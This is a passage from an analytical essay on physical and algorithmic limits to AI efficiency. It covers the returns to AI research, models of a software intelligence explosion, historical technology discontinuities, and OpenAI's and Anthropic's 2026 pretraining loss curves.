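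| Landauer's limit, 384 erasures per operation | 9 × 10¹⁷ |
| Landauer's limit, 10 erasures per operation | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

On these figures, the brain is about five times as efficient as today's chips at 8 bits, and ordinary chips could eventually become about 25 times as efficient as the brain. Carlsmith's full range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second puts the brain between 5 × 10¹¹ and 5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per joule, so today's chips might already be more efficient than the brain.

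At Landauer's limit, the brain's 20 watts would be enough for about 10²² bit erasures per second. Riedel expects the real number to be far lower, because much of what happens in brain cells only keeps them alive and some biological signals use billions of molecules to convey about 5 bits. The essay *Brain Efficiency* puts the brain much closer to its limit, because it assumes that a signal needs a minimum amount of energy to cross each tiny segment of wire, in brains and chips alike. *The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* rejects that analysis. Frank's account of superconducting circuits, which can carry signals with very little loss, also suggests that the energy used in wires depends on how they are built.

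Energy per operation is a poor guide to energy per useful result. A person writing 40 words a minute uses about 30 joules of brain energy per word, while a language model uses about 1 joule per token by Tkachenko's figure. The person's words may be much better, but physical limits don't determine how much better.

### Moving data

Moving numbers often takes more energy than calculating with them. In Ho and colleagues' figures, a 16-bit operation takes about 0.15 picojoules, while reading one bit from a chip's main memory takes about 5 picojoules. Fetching one 16-bit number therefore uses as much energy as about 500 operations.

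Moving data also takes time. A language model writes one token after another, and the chip has to read the model's parameters from memory for each one. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) reports that the arithmetic speed of Nvidia's chips rose 80-fold between 2012 and 2022, while their memory bandwidth, the rate at which they can read data from memory, rose only 17-fold.

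According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia launches Vera Rubin NVL72 AI supercomputer at CES*, the Rubin chip can perform 50 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second but read only 22 trillion bytes from memory, so it can do about 2,300 operations in the time it takes to read one byte. A byte holds two 4-bit parameters, which take part in only 4 operations per token, so a chip generating text for one user would leave more than 99.8% of its arithmetic capacity idle. Serving about 570 users at once would balance arithmetic with memory reads, because the chip could read each parameter once and use it for all of them. But the chip must also store and read separate information about each user's earlier text. Training is less affected because a model processes many tokens together.

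Distance causes delays as well. Light travels 16 centimetres during one tick of an H100's clock and takes about 600 ticks to cross a 100-metre hall. More chips can't speed up a calculation whose steps have to happen in order. When a model is too big for one chip, its chips have to exchange many small messages, and Ma and Patterson say that delay matters more than bandwidth for these messages.

Which algorithms are efficient therefore depends partly on the hardware. An LSTM would keep fewer chips busy than a Transformer even if it needed no more FLOP, because it can't process the tokens of a training text in parallel. Mixture-of-experts saves FLOP but increases the demands on memory and communication. Diffusion, which drafts a whole output at once and then refines it repeatedly, mainly needs extra arithmetic. Counting only FLOP favours mixture-of-experts and penalises diffusion, although a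 chip with idle arithmetic units may run diffusion well.

New hardware could change the ranking. Ma and Patterson propose stacks of flash memory with ten times the capacity of today's fast memory, which would suit very large mixture-of-experts models. By contrast, *A3C3* (2026) argues that developers should redesign how models generate text to fit the hardware.

### The ultimate limits

Quantum mechanics allows far more computation than any of these ceilings do. Hans Bremermann's limit, from the 1960s, is the energy in a computer's mass divided by Planck's constant, or about 1.4 × 10⁵⁰ bits per second for a kilogram. Seth Lloyd's limit, published in 2000, is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second for the same mass. A computer could reach it only by using all the energy in its mass for computing.

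Energy supply would constrain any foreseeable computer long before Lloyd's limit did. At Forethought's Landauer ceiling, the sun's entire output could power about 10⁴⁶ FLOP per second, roughly 1/50,000 of Lloyd's limit for a one-kilogram computer.

### Software and hardware together

Gains from software and hardware multiply, so their OOMs add. Forethought combines its estimate of about 12 OOMs from software with about 6 from chip technology:

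10¹² × 10⁶ = 10¹⁸

The total is 18 OOMs of effective compute for the same energy. Present chip technology allows only about 2 of the 6 hardware OOMs, so without a new kind of chip the total would be about 14. The software figure is much less certain than the hardware one, and any error in it changes the total by the same amount.

Adding the hardware and algorithmic gains also assumes that no improvement is counted in both. Low-precision arithmetic could easily be counted twice, since a Rubin site performs about 12 times as many operations at 4 bits as at 16. A chip designer might count that speedup as better hardware, and a researcher who found a way to use 4-bit numbers without losing accuracy might count it as a better algorithm. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) avoids this double counting by measuring compute as the work a standard version of the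 model would need, whatever precision the real one uses.

Gaining the full 18 orders of magnitude would also require the best algorithms to run well on the most efficient chips. If the best way to learn involved constantly looking things up in a huge memory, more efficient arithmetic would help very little.

Software gains can arrive sooner than hardware gains because they work on existing chips. Forethought estimates that training a new leading model takes about three months, whereas a new chip technology takes many months to bring into factories and many more to produce in quantity.

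## What could stop research before the limits are reached

Even if the limits are far away, reaching them may take more research than anyone can do. Suppose the limit is 10 orders of magnitude away, or about 33 doublings of efficiency, and each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. A team of constant size that needs six months for the first doubling would need 256 years for the tenth.

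AI companies have so far kept up partly by hiring. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that staff at the leading laboratories grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025. The number of human researchers can't grow that fast for long, but AI systems might take over the research. Every improvement in their software would then add to the research effort. If this feedback kept accelerating progress on a fixed stock of chips, the result would be a software intelligence explosion. Whether that happens depends largely on r, the returns to software research.

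### The growth equation

Davidson and Houlden of Forethought model research with an equation that, without its constants, is

g = L^a × C^(1−a) × S^(−b)

Here g is the growth rate of software, L is the amount of thinking put into research, C is the compute available for experiments, and S is the current level of software. The power a reflects how much thinking matters compared with experiments. Davidson and Houlden set it at 0.5, so four times as much thinking doubles the pace of progress. The power b reflects how quickly ideas become harder to find. They set it at 0.25, so a 16-fold improvement in software halves the pace if L and C stay the same.

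Software doubles, by their definition, when the same chips can run twice as many copies of an AI, or when the AI improves in some other way that helps research equally. Once AI does all the research, L therefore grows with S. It grows more slowly than S, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Davidson and Houlden raise the number of researchers to the power 0.6, so doubling it increases L by about 50%. With C fixed, the growth rate is then proportional to

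S^(0.6 × 0.5 − 0.25) = S^0.05

The exponent is positive, so progress accelerates, but each doubling of software raises the pace by only 3.5%.

The returns to research, r, compare the two parts of that exponent:

r = (0.6 × 0.5) / 0.25 = 1.2

r is how many times software doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last. If r is 1, every doubling takes the same time, and if r is below 1, progress slows even though AI systems keep improving themselves.

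### Where the estimate of 1.2 comes from

Davidson and Houlden started from Epoch AI's finding that training efficiency in image recognition doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They then adjusted this figure five times.

| Reason for the adjustment | Change | Resulting r |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point: image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces smarter models | × 2 | 2.8 |
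| Post-training brings further gains | × 1.45 | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | × 0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of hardware stays fixed | × 9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns worsen before AI takes over research | − 0.5 | 1.2 |

The first adjustment includes a doubling because smarter researchers are worth more than extra ones. Davidson and Houlden chose to count each doubling of training efficiency as two doublings in the number of AI researchers. Small machine-learning experiments suggested a figure of about 1.7, and studies of human productivity suggested 2.5.

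The factor of 9/16 adjusts for easy discoveries that became possible only because hardware kept growing. It is the ratio of two estimates of how long efficiency in image recognition takes to double. Epoch AI's estimate is 9 months. OpenAI's is 16 months, measured with performance held at AlexNet's level, which removes much of the benefit of larger hardware. For the last adjustment, Davidson and Houlden assumed that r falls steadily to zero at a limit 10 OOMs away. Starting from 1.7, r would fall by 0.17 for each OOM, or by about 0.5 over the 3 OOMs of progress they expected by 2030.

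Small changes to these judgements can move r across the threshold. Replacing the 2 in the first adjustment with 1.7 lowers r to about 1.0, and replacing it with 2.5 raises r to 1.5. Davidson and Houlden allow for a threefold error either way, which gives a range from 0.4 to 3.6, and they spread probability evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale. That choice alone implies a 58% chance that r is above 1.

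Tadepalli collected other published estimates. Two of them come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), by Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill.

| Source | Central r | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Davidson and Houlden | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Image recognition, adjusted |
| Ho and Whitfill | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Image recognition |
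| Ho and Whitfill | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | none given | 1–4 | Several areas of AI |

*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad, 2024) argues that predictions of AI quickly improving itself far beyond human intelligence rest on poorly supported assumptions about growth. The width of these ranges supports that criticism, but it doesn't show that r is below 1.

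### How long progress would keep accelerating

In Davidson and Houlden's model, r falls by the same amount each time software efficiency doubles, and reaches zero at the effective limit. The midpoint of their range for the distance to that limit is 11 orders of magnitude (OOMs). If r starts at 1.2, it falls by about 0.11 per OOM and drops below 1 after 1.8 OOMs, when software has become about 70 times more efficient. Progress would continue through the remaining 9 OOMs, but it would keep slowing.

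The acceleration in this central case is also slight. If each doubling of efficiency counts as one doubling of software, the equation gives a peak pace only about 12% above the starting pace. Nearly all the extra speed comes from the initial jump when AI takes over the research.

To estimate that jump, Davidson and Houlden imagine replacing every researcher with 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast. In their equation, the larger number of researchers multiplies the pace by 30^0.3, or 2.8, and the faster thinking multiplies it by 30^0.5, or 5.5, so together they multiply it by about 15. Surveys of AI researchers implied jumps of between 10 and 28. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower median of 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because weaker AI systems would already have made the easiest improvements.

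Davidson and Houlden ran simulations with values drawn from all these ranges. In about 60% of the runs, AI made more than three years of progress within one year, and in about 20% it made more than ten. A year of progress means as much as AI has recently made in a year, and they attribute half of that to growing compute. Three years of progress without extra compute therefore requires six years of software progress at the recent pace.

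The distance to the limit matters mainly for the more extreme outcome, ten years of progress in one. Davidson and Houlden say this requires a limit more than 10 OOMs away and returns that stay favourable until software gets close to it. They acknowledge that they only assume r falls steadily. Returns could worsen far from the limit if many improvements needed enormous experiments, or they could stay favourable until the last OOM. In a version of the simulation that starts earlier, with AI gradually taking over research, the chance of ten years of progress in one rises to 32%.

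### Too little compute for experiments

Davidson and Houlden's equation assumes that extra thinking can partly make up for a lack of experiments. It uses an elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily one input can replace another, of 1. At 0, the inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like taxis and taxi drivers, so a million AI researchers with no additional compute would add nothing. Above 1, thinking could keep speeding up research even if experiments did not increase.

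Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this elasticity in 2025, using changes in the relative prices of labour and compute. Tadepalli reports that they got 2.58 when they counted all research compute, but −0.10, effectively zero, when they counted experiments at the scale of the largest models. These results support opposite conclusions, and which is right depends on how many discoveries need large experiments.

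Researchers often need large-scale experiments to test new ideas. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Companies also use most of their research compute for experiments. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that final training runs took only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024.

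Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that better algorithms also make experiments more efficient, so the same chips could run more of them. This is true of experiments that need a model of a certain ability, since training such a model takes less and less compute, but not of tests that have to use as much compute as the largest model.

Davidson and Houlden respond to the concern about those large tests by pointing out that software has improved quickly even though companies have not been able to run more of them. Compute has grown, but so has the size of the largest training runs. This shows that a few large experiments were enough for the recent pace of progress, but not that they would be enough for a pace eight times faster.

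Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027*, a set of forecasts of AI progress, guessed that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%. That corresponds to an exponent of about 0.22 on C, less than half the 0.5 in Davidson and Houlden's equation. But these guesses are about research by people, who think far more slowly than the imagined AI systems and so need fewer experiments a day.

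Erdil and Barnett think progress would keep accelerating for at most about 1 OOM, which is close to the 1.8 OOMs in Davidson and Houlden's central case. The two pairs disagree more about what follows, because Davidson and Houlden expect progress to stay fast for several more OOMs.

A test by METR suggests another reason extra AI labour might add little. METR had AI agents try to speed up training in the NanoGPT contest and compared the results with what people achieve for the same money. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run, while human work kept producing improvements for longer. The agents' curve comes from a single run, and better agents may get further. If they don't, running many more copies of them would add little to research.

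### The time that training takes

Training a new model can take months, and AI systems don't benefit from an improvement to their training until the next model is ready. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that if each generation takes a fixed time, growth can't become infinite within a finite period, however large the improvements are, though it can still be very fast.

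Developers could also use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. Davidson and Houlden tested this by requiring the length of a training run to halve whenever the pace of progress doubled. Each halving uses up one doubling of software efficiency. The chance of more than three years of progress in one year stayed at about 57%, because in most of their simulations the pace doesn't double many times after the initial jump, so shortening the runs uses up few doublings.

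### Scarce data

If most past gains came from better data, as Millidge argues, AI researchers would have to keep improving the data as well as the algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think that filtering web text gives a one-time boost. They are more hopeful about data for post-training, because AI systems could help design the tasks that other systems learn from. Ho likewise suggests that better training tasks alone might be enough for a software intelligence explosion.

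This is easiest where a computer can check the answers, as in programming and mathematics. Progress might therefore accelerate there while abilities that depend on experience of the outside world improve slowly. This narrow progress could keep the feedback going if AI research mainly needs skills that a computer can check. The feedback would stall if research also needed judgement that AI systems could learn only from scarce data.

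Even within AI research, some gains run out quickly. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of the low-level programs that carry out a model's arithmetic on a chip. If these programs already achieve 50% of the best possible efficiency, they can improve by only a factor of two. AI that was very good at this kind of work but poor at finding new training methods would cause a short burst of progress, after which the lack of better training methods would limit further gains.

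Tom Davidson argues in Forethought's podcast *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) that scarce data would not stop an intelligence explosion. But he and Houlden acknowledged in an earlier paper that AI systems might have to use a lot of compute to generate good data. With a fixed stock of chips, that would leave less compute for experiments and for running AI researchers.

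### Improvements that need larger training runs

Most of the past gain that Gundlach and colleagues reconstructed came from changes that save more compute as training runs grow. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware would be roughly fixed, so training runs could not grow much. Ho argues that published estimates of r are too high because they credit researchers with gains that partly came from larger runs.

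He also sees an error in the opposite direction. Many estimates assume that efficiency improves 3× a year, while his best guess is 10×. If research effort grew at the same rate as before, that would roughly double r, since log 10 is 2.1 times log 3. On balance, he finds a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before he studied the problem, but he still gives about a 15% chance to software progress as fast as 5 OOMs in a year. He says large improvements that don't need larger runs may exist, but researchers would probably have found them already if they were easy to find.

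Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that this effect lowers r but thinks it is small. He argues that its size depends on how companies measure their own progress, and illustrates this with invented numbers. A company trains its best model with 10²⁵ FLOP in 2025 and its successor with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026. It calculates that the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the successor, so it reports a gain of

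10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) = 3.3

To find the gain on fixed hardware, the company would train a model with the 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP. If the 2025 methods needed 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match that smaller model, the gain would be 2.5 instead of 3.3.

Both calculations compare 2025 methods with 2026 methods, and all of these use Transformers, so the Transformer's growing advantage over the LSTM doesn't affect either one. Comparisons across many years have a much bigger problem. In Forethought's calculation for 2017 to 2025, holding compute fixed removes half of the orders of magnitude from the reconstructed gain.

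Davidson's reply depends on a guess that companies measure progress this way, and he asks them to publish both calculations. His reply also does less to defend the estimates of r in the table above, because they come from public data covering many years rather than from companies' yearly comparisons.

A small correction can also matter a lot when r is close to 1. In Davidson's invented example, moving from 3.3 to 2.5 reduces the logarithm of the gain by about a quarter. The same proportional reduction would lower an r of 1.2 to 0.9, and progress would slow down instead of accelerating. But Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 already includes a large cut for fixed hardware, so applying the full reduction would partly double-count that effect.

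Fixed hardware might also make the next Transformer harder to discover, because AI researchers with small budgets for experiments could overlook a design that only does well at large scale. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which capability is

C = min(A, T) × T

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Better algorithms help until A equals T. After that, capability stays at T² until someone builds more hardware.

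But they also suggest that researchers may have found so many methods that work best at large scale because they were planning ever larger runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers could look for methods that suited the hardware they had. There is some precedent. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes DeepSeek's models, developed under hardware limits, as using algorithms that gave leading performance without the largest amounts of compute. Even without more compute, researchers with enough chips for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP could test designs at scales far beyond those at which the Transformer first proved better.

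### Efficiency and capability as separate requirements

Tadepalli's model separates two kinds of progress that r combines. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is how much work a unit of compute yields on those tasks. A software intelligence explosion can happen only if both improve fast enough.

If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit how much research gets done. For example, if every task is essential and AI can do 90% of them, the same human staff can produce at most ten times as much research, no matter how many copies of the AI are running. If only capability improves, a fixed amount of AI labour has to be spread over more and more tasks.

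Each kind of progress has its own version of r. For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the yearly growth rate of efficiency (0.92) by that of research staff (0.86), both in natural logarithms, and gets 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons, which have doubled about every 131 days since 2023. From the spread of task lengths in METR's tests, he estimates that each doubling lets AI do about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. After removing the part of this trend due to more compute, he gets an r of 3.45.

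Both central estimates are above 1, but both returns exceed 1 in only 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. He warns against reading this as a probability because the data are too poor. He is more confident that efficiency would be the obstacle, since it has the lower return in 80% of the simulations. A software intelligence explosion occurs in 85% of the fifth of simulations with the fastest efficiency progress and in none of the fifth with the slowest.

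The dispute over scale affects this result too. Tadepalli gives a sixth of the weight in his efficiency figure to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of gains that don't depend on scale, which grew at a rate of only 0.09 a year. The efficiency return would be about 1.26 without that estimate and about 0.1 with it alone. Tadepalli's model also leaves out compute for experiments, so 49% may be too high even if his other inputs are right.

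### How much each better model helps

Cunningham and colleagues express the condition for self-sustaining acceleration in terms that companies could measure. Progress accelerates without extra hardware or people if

return to research × research gain per point of capability × 6.5 > 1

Points are measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which rises by 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural log of effective compute, or about 15 points for each tenfold increase. Cunningham and colleagues set the return to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both grown about threefold a year. Each additional point must then make research at least 1/6.5, or 15%, more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so on these figures Anthropic would meet the condition if that upgrade made its research 15% more productive.

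Their rough estimate of the real gain is 9%. Engineers at Anthropic said that Claude made them about four times as productive in 2026, whereas studies from early 2025 had shown no clear benefit. Claude's score rose by 16 points in between, and

4^(1/16) = 1.09

Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers surveyed by METR reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. But Cunningham and colleagues also think the gain per point has been increasing.

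The 15% threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10× a year, as Ho guesses, while research inputs still grow threefold, the return to research is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. However, research inputs are probably growing faster too. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

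### What laboratories report about AI's help with research

Anthropic reports that the number of lines of code each of its engineers adds to its software per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. It also reports that, in a comparison of decisions made during AI research, Claude Mythos Preview did better than people 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for the Claude models of 2025.

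More code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them, so evidence from outside Anthropic is more useful. METR assessed the effect of AI on the company's research in November 2026. Davidson (2026) writes in *Updates from METR report* that, taken at face value, the assessment shows a speed-up that is larger and rising faster than he had expected. He treats it as strong evidence that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderate evidence that progress would then keep accelerating.

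## Whether a large gain could arrive suddenly

Even if AI research doesn't keep accelerating, one large improvement could make AI systems much more capable within months. AI Impacts, a project that studies how AI may develop, measures a jump in a technology by how many years of progress at the earlier rate it equals. If a technology had been gaining 1 unit a year and then gained 30 units at once, the jump equals 30 years of progress. According to Discover, the project counts a jump of more than 10 years as a moderate discontinuity and one of more than 100 years as a large one.

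Compute efficiency improves by multiplication, so the size of a jump in years is

years = log(gain) / log(yearly improvement)

| Yearly improvement before the jump | A 100-fold gain is worth | Gain needed for a 10-year jump |
|---|---|---|
| 3× | 4.2 years | 59,000-fold |
| 6× | 2.6 years | 60 million-fold |
| 10× | 2 years | 10 billion-fold |

A 100-fold gain would not count as even a moderate discontinuity, because AI algorithms already improve so fast. It could still have enormous effects, because developers could use it on the chips they already own. A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would then produce a model that previously needed 10²⁸, the amount Davidson and Houlden assumed for an AI able to replace human researchers. Getting from 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ through larger runs alone would take more than three years, with compute growing fourfold a year. A leading training run takes about three months,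 so the new model could be ready within months of the discovery.

### Discoveries, bursts and thresholds

A large, sudden gain could come from a single discovery. For example, the fast Fourier transform, presented in one 1965 paper, cut the work of computing the Fourier transform of a million samples about 50,000-fold.

Many small improvements can also look like a jump if they arrive together. The 77 records in the NanoGPT speedrun each increased training speed by less than 5% on average, but together they made training 31 times faster. A company that had made the same improvements in secret and released one model at the end would have seemed to make a single large advance.

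Some improvements might also be useless until researchers find a missing piece, and then all become useful at once. The experiment that combined model recipes and training data from 2019 to 2025 showed little sign of this. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, report that adding the separate effects of recipe and data explained 88% of the variation in test scores. The better data helped old recipes too.

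Abilities can also appear suddenly while efficiency improves smoothly. Suppose a task has 100 steps and any mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time completes the task 0.6% of the time. At 99% per step it succeeds 37% of the time, and at 99.9% it succeeds 90% of the time. Someone who tracked only completed tasks would see the model go from useless to reliable, though its accuracy per step rose by only about five percentage points.

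### How often technologies have jumped

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) lists ten events that each clearly brought, all at once, as much progress on at least one measure as more than a century at the earlier rate, and 53 more that were smaller or less certain. Discover describes two of the early finds, nuclear weapons and the high-temperature superconductors that appeared from 1986. The first nuclear weapons advanced explosives by as much as about 6,000 years at the earlier rate.

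These counts overstate the probability of a jump in a typical technology. AI Impacts (2019) started with about ninety suggestions, many from friends and from people who answered questions on Facebook and Quora. People tend to suggest technologies because they remember a dramatic change, so the sample contains far more jumps than a random one would. Counting a jump on any interesting measure raises the number further, because most technologies have several such measures.

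The project eventually examined 37 trends. If each had covered 100 years, ten large jumps would mean one per trend every 370 years. The true rate for an ordinary technology is probably lower because of how the project selected its cases. Jumps equal to 10 years of progress are more common, but AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* still calls them rare. It considers several arguments that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, would be an exception, and finds them unconvincing but not decisively wrong.

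That low rate leaves out cases in which a measure first rises from zero. A threshold would show up as such a case, when an AI system first gained an ability that none had before, so the rate is weak evidence about thresholds. Most of the record also concerns physical technologies, which people have to manufacture, whereas an algorithm can spread as fast as people can copy it.

### Why the Transformer's gain looked gradual

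The Transformer may be the most valuable discovery in the history of language models, yet published trends show no huge leap in 2017. Its advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, roughly to the power 0.42 in Gundlach and colleagues' measurements. With compute growing fourfold a year, the advantage would increase by a factor of

4^0.42 = 1.8

each year. One discovery can therefore look like a steady trend for a decade.

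A similar discovery today could have a more sudden effect, because developers already have the compute for very large runs. Suppose a new design reduced the compute needed 3-fold at 10²⁰ FLOP and its advantage grew with the same exponent. At 10²⁶ FLOP the reduction would be about 1,000-fold, and a company could go from the small test to the large run within a year. This assumes that the advantage keeps growing over six orders of magnitude, which the small test could not show. A careful company would also try the design at several scales in between, so its staff would expect the gain before the large run, even if it surprised the public.

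### OpenAI's loss curve

The best recent evidence of a possible jump comes from OpenAI. On 22 November 2026, its chief scientist published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which gives the pretraining losses of the company's models since GPT-3.5. Pachocki regards most AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence a model gains from being trained to predict, or equivalently to compress, a very large body of data. On this view, loss directly measures progress.

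OpenAI measured the loss (log-perplexity) on code from its own software that the models had not seen in training. Code is more predictable than ordinary text, so these losses are lower than Chinchilla's. The values below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts each loss into the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the correct tokens.

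| Model or forecast | Loss | Probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range in which Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

Cotra and Denain of METR fitted two straight lines to the data for 13 models, leaving out an unreleased one. The loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, gives METR's range for the speedup as four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend.

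On the central fit, progress in the nine months from February to November equaled about five years of progress at the earlier rate. That is only half of what AI Impacts defines as a moderate discontinuity. If the new rate lasts, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about five months, compared with almost three years at the old rate. Pachocki thinks another rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027.

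The mathematics results seem to reflect a threshold, since the loss had fallen by only 0.15 since GPT-4. But a threshold is hard to use for prediction. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

### How much of the break is algorithmic

A lower loss can come from better algorithms, better data or a larger training run, and OpenAI's curve does not separate these causes. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, asks for the same losses plotted against training FLOP. That graph would show whether the new models fall below the old scaling curve or only lie further along it.

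The LessWrong user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an explanation that needs no breakthrough. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had solved its pretraining problems, it could quickly train several larger models on compute it already had. gw does not claim certainty, but considers this the default explanation, which any alternative must improve on, and criticises METR for leaving it out.

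Don't Worry About the Vase points out that the loss hardly changed from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later, but began to improve with GPT-5.3. A company that had put off using its improvements would see this pattern.

The Chinchilla formula gives a rough estimate of the total gain. In it, the gap between the loss and its irreducible level is inversely proportional to compute to the power 0.18. The irreducible loss for OpenAI's code is unknown, so the table lists the gain implied by the fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 under several assumed values.

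| Assumed irreducible loss | Growth in effective compute since GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 5× |
| 0.5 | 13× |
| 0.6 | 40× |

These figures are only illustrative, because the Chinchilla formula describes ordinary text and different models. The figures also combine the effects of larger training runs and better methods. In the middle case, if the training run were ten times larger, algorithms and data would account for only a further 1.3×.

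They are also surprisingly small. If OpenAI's pretraining compute had grown fourfold a year, it would have risen 64-fold in three years without any improvement in methods. The break in 2026 looks more like OpenAI catching up with the long-term trend than moving ahead of it, unless the irreducible loss is above 0.6.

Part of the break could also be measurement error. OpenAI changed its tokeniser between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer one has a larger vocabulary and tends to produce fewer, longer tokens, which are harder to predict. If OpenAI did not correct for this, the curve understates the progress made before 2026 and exaggerates the later speed-up. Toby Ord worries that the curve's shape is an artefact, and OpenAI admits that its test set is small.

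Another objection is that recent models train on more code, so a test on code makes them look better than they are. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* tested 19 open-weight models on code, web pages and a mixture of other texts. Their losses on the three collections were closely correlated, which weakens the objection, though OpenAI's models could differ.

### Capability scores jumped at other times

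If the fall in loss had made models proportionally more capable, their benchmark scores should also have begun to rise faster in early 2026. Techkoll reports that METR found no such acceleration in either the Epoch Capabilities Index or its own METR Capability Index.

In a research note of 5 December, three METR researchers suggest a reason. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and both indexes let them write freely. If models get better at using those extra tokens, their scores can rise while the loss hardly changes. A fall in loss can also have less effect on scores if this skill is improving more slowly. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says that such notes get less review than its reports.

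The scores did speed up earlier, when OpenAI's loss was nearly flat. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index began to grow 90% faster in April 2024, and that METR's time horizons began to grow 40% faster that October. Both changes came around the time leading companies turned to reinforcement learning and step-by-step reasoning.

nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, looks at the companies separately. The 2024 change appears in OpenAI's scores but not in Anthropic's. Anthropic's scores began to rise about twice as fast in late 2025. Many people credit that second change to AI agents helping with research, but nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic was simply later to benefit from large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning.

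If so, one discovery sped up each company's progress once, on a different date for each. It changed the rate of progress instead of producing a single step, so a search for sudden leaps in capability scores could miss it.

### Anthropic's curve and what loss leaves out

Anthropic published its own loss curve on 4 December 2026. Techkoll reports that, in METR's reading, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but less clearly than OpenAI's. This may be partly because OpenAI's loss was fairly flat before 2026, while Anthropic's kept falling. The two companies used different test data, so their loss values are not directly comparable.

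The difference between the curves supports gw's explanation. A breakthrough known to the whole field should have bent both curves sharply, whereas a delay at OpenAI would mainly affect OpenAI's curve. The evidence is weak, though, because OpenAI might have made a discovery that Anthropic lacked.

Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool because researchers can use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But Techkoll also reports that Kaplan found large-scale reinforcement learning greatly raised capability with almost no change in loss. Similarly, overfeed.news reports OpenAI's statement that letting a model reason step by step does not lower its perplexity.

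Ivanov's study shows that models can become more capable without a lower loss. Among models with the same loss, those released a year later scored 6.9 points higher on the Epoch Capabilities Index (95% interval 4.8 to 9.0). The best open-weight models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about half of that improvement came from something other than better prediction. By Cunningham and colleagues' conversion, 6.9 points equal a roughly threefold rise in effective compute. Some of that rise came from using more compute for reinforcement learning and longer answers, so not all of it reflects better efficiency.

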